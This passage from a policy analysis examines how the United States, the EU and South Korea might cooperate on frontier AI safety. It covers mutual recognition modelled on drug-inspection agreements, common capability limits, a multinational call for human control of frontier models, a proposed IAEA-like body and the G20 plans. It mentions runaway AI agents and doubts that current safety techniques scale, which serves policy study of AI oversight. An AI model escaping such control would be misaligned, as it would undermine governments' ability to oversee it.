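The United States and the EU first agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories in 1998. They gave themselves three years to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent, and missed the deadline. In 2012 Congress passed a law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on foreign inspections and share trade secrets with foreign inspectors. From 2014, FDA staff observed audits of the EU's national inspectorates. A revised agreement took effect in November 2017 for eight EU countries and covered all 28 by July 2019, 21 years after the first attempt.

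Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, the EU now generally accepts an FDA report on a drug factory in Ohio, and the FDA accepts an Irish report on one in Cork. Both can use the time they save to inspect factories in countries whose inspectorates they know less well. The agreement is deliberately narrow, so either side can still inspect any factory, and each decides for itself whether to approve the medicine made there.

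#### What AI lacks

In both industries, two regulators with similar binding rules and the power to inspect companies agreed to trust each other's work. CAISI has no binding rules and can't inspect companies. It also may not be able to share a developer's secrets with foreign officials, which the FDA could do only after Congress changed the law.

A developer can also change an AI model within weeks of a test, whereas an aircraft design can stay in production for decades and a factory inspection report remains useful for years. Engineers have learned from a century of accidents how aircraft fail, but AI reviewers are still discovering how models fail.

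Mutual recognition of safety reviews suited commercial interests better in aviation than it would in AI. Boeing wanted to sell in Europe and Airbus wanted to sell in America, so each side could offer the other the same benefit. Most frontier AI developers are American, and recognition could spare them European and Korean reviews. But the French developer Mistral would gain almost nothing, because the United States has no compulsory review to excuse it from.

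Existing law allows one jurisdiction to accept another's assessments or rules only in limited cases. Article 39 of the AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk products such as medical devices if the EU has an agreement with their country, but it does not cover frontier models. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if a suitable one is adopted.

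South Korea could do something similar without a treaty or any change by the EU. In its notice on the safety duties, MSIT could let a company submit the risk report it wrote for the AI Office, with a supplement on Korean-language risks. Companies would save some work, and MSIT would get a fuller report than its own draft rules seem likely to produce, though MSIT would have less say over what the report covers.

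### Common limits

With common limits, all three governments might, for example, ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help with making a pathogen, unless tests show that its filters prevent this. A developer could then no longer launch a risky model first where the rules are weakest.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States, South Korea, the EU and 25 other governments committed to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More than two years later, the three governments still used different triggers for their reviews, and none had set a level of danger at which a release becomes unlawful.

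Existing law gives the EU and South Korea some power to set ability limits for AI models. The Commission can restrict a model after an evaluation raises serious concern, and it could publish the levels of ability that would normally lead it to do so. South Korea's science ministry (MSIT) could put similar levels in its notice and enforce them through corrective orders, although a company might argue that this goes beyond a law about assessing and reducing risk. The American government has no general power to set such limits. An export-control letter can cut off foreign users, but Congress would have to pass a law before the government could stop a release to Americans.

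The EU would gain the most from common limits, because American companies could no longer complain that European rules alone hold them back, but it would lose some freedom to be stricter than the others. South Korea would gain some protection from models that its own institute can't test, but many people in its industry worry about falling behind. At a seminar held by the presidential AI strategy committee in October, the head of the Korean developer Upstage argued that the country should catch up technically before it considers slowing down, according to iNews24. Another speaker wanted South Korea to build its own capacity to evaluate and control models while pursuing international cooperation.

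The United States would give up the most under shared limits, because its companies lead the field and limits that left out Chinese developers would help their main rivals. This is the main reason talks between Washington and Beijing matter to Brussels and Seoul. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed a channel for AI concerns in September, and Axios reported days later that they had agreed to a dialogue. A channel for incidents would fall far short of shared limits, but if the United States is willing to warn China about a runaway AI agent, it would find it hard to explain why it can't also warn South Korea.

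Limits also need tests that officials can rely on. Britain's AI Security Institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Tests can show that a model has crossed a limit more reliably than they can show that it has stayed below one.

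### Who wants what

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a call for companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. The first signatories, listed in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) counted 21 countries. The first list did not include South Korea, the United States, China or Britain.

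Von der Leyen's signature is significant because the call asks for more than EU law requires. The AI Act makes developers test their models but doesn't require independent evaluators. However, the call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it sets no thresholds and creates no testing regime.

#### An international body

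The call also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer such a body to be inside the UN, but told Politico that governments should keep their options open so that nobody rejects it just for being part of the UN. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, which relays the interview, suggests that he had Trump in mind.

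The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on verification than on standards. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and leave physical traces, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives. The IAEA also can't shut down a reactor, and it can report a country's violations to the UN Security Council only because governments have signed treaties that define them. An AI body without such treaties could do little about a dangerous model beyond calling a meeting, but it could still maintain common test methods and train evaluators in countries that have none.

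Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years, and said the EU and the United States could hold developers to account now by enforcing the AI Act and existing laws against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right about the timing, but enforcing existing law would not help the Korean AISI get access to a model, and governments can prosecute and negotiate at the same time.

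#### The United States and Britain

The Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, but the administration is willing to cooperate on protecting technology. On 15 November 2026, the United States, South Korea and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. They promised to safeguard technology whose theft would give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the European Commission was expected to sign too. The declaration provides for working groups, including one on security. Members could use that group to agree on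 how to handle secret test material, although nothing suggests that they plan to.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit that November. Andy Burnham's four principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain's institute was also due to propose technical standards before the G20's Miami meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, the EU, South Korea and China. But its declarations are not binding and require consensus, so the compact can include only what Washington and Beijing will both accept. The technical standards may be more useful, because an institute can adopt them without waiting for a summit.

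#### Developers

OpenAI wants the United States to lead work on international technical standards, and suggested using the existing network of institutes, including South Korea's (세계일보, *핀란드 등 20개국, AI 통제 글로벌 감독 체계 촉구*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Declaration, while Google, Meta and xAI were not on the published list.

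Common rules would save frontier AI companies money, which is not a reason to oppose them. The greater risk is that the companies write rules that suit themselves. According to ZDNet Korea, the safety debate is narrowing to the countries and firms that own frontier models, and those firms are starting to shape the tests and standards as well. Smaller developers and countries without such models would then have to follow rules they had little part in writing. Government evaluators are important here because they can tell when a standard is easy for the company that proposed it to pass.

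### What is likely by the end of 2028

| Form of cooperation | Would it need new law? | Likely within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | No for general alerts; the EU needs a confidentiality arrangement to share company secrets | Yes, at least informally |
| Shared test methods | No | Yes, apart from secret tasks |
| Shared test results | No, if the developer consents | For open-weight models and a few others |
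| Mutual recognition | Yes in the United States, and probably in the EU | Not among all three; South Korea might accept EU reports |
| Common binding limits | Yes in the United States | No |

Governments are likely to warn each other about incidents because doing so takes little effort and the need is obvious. The public learned of the June break-in at Australia's health data portal only in September. Governments will also look better if they hear about attacks from each other rather than from journalists. South Korea's unfinished notice is the main thing that could delay a formal arrangement, since MSIT can hardly agree on a common definition of an incident before it has settled its own.

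Test methods will probably converge further even if relations between the governments worsen, because the people who develop them already work together and can all use published code. Sharing results depends much more on politics. A developer might allow its results to be shared after its model is released and the weaknesses are fixed. Before release, when the results would be most useful, the White House will probably not share them.

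Mutual recognition has to wait until Congress makes reviews compulsory in the United States, by passing something like the American AI Security Act. The FDA gained the legal authority to recognise foreign inspections in 2012 and began recognising European ones in 2017. At the same pace, a law passed in 2027 would lead to the first recognised AI reviews in 2032, long after today's models are obsolete. Officials could move faster if they planned for recognition from the start, for example by letting evaluators from other governments observe their tests now.

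Binding common limits are the least likely form of cooperation. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and his administration opposes both licensing at home and regulation from abroad. A serious accident could change that quickly, as Claude Mythos changed the administration's attitude to testing in the spring of 2026. But an alarmed government tends to use the powers it already has. In Washington those are export controls, which restrict what leaves the country, even to allies.
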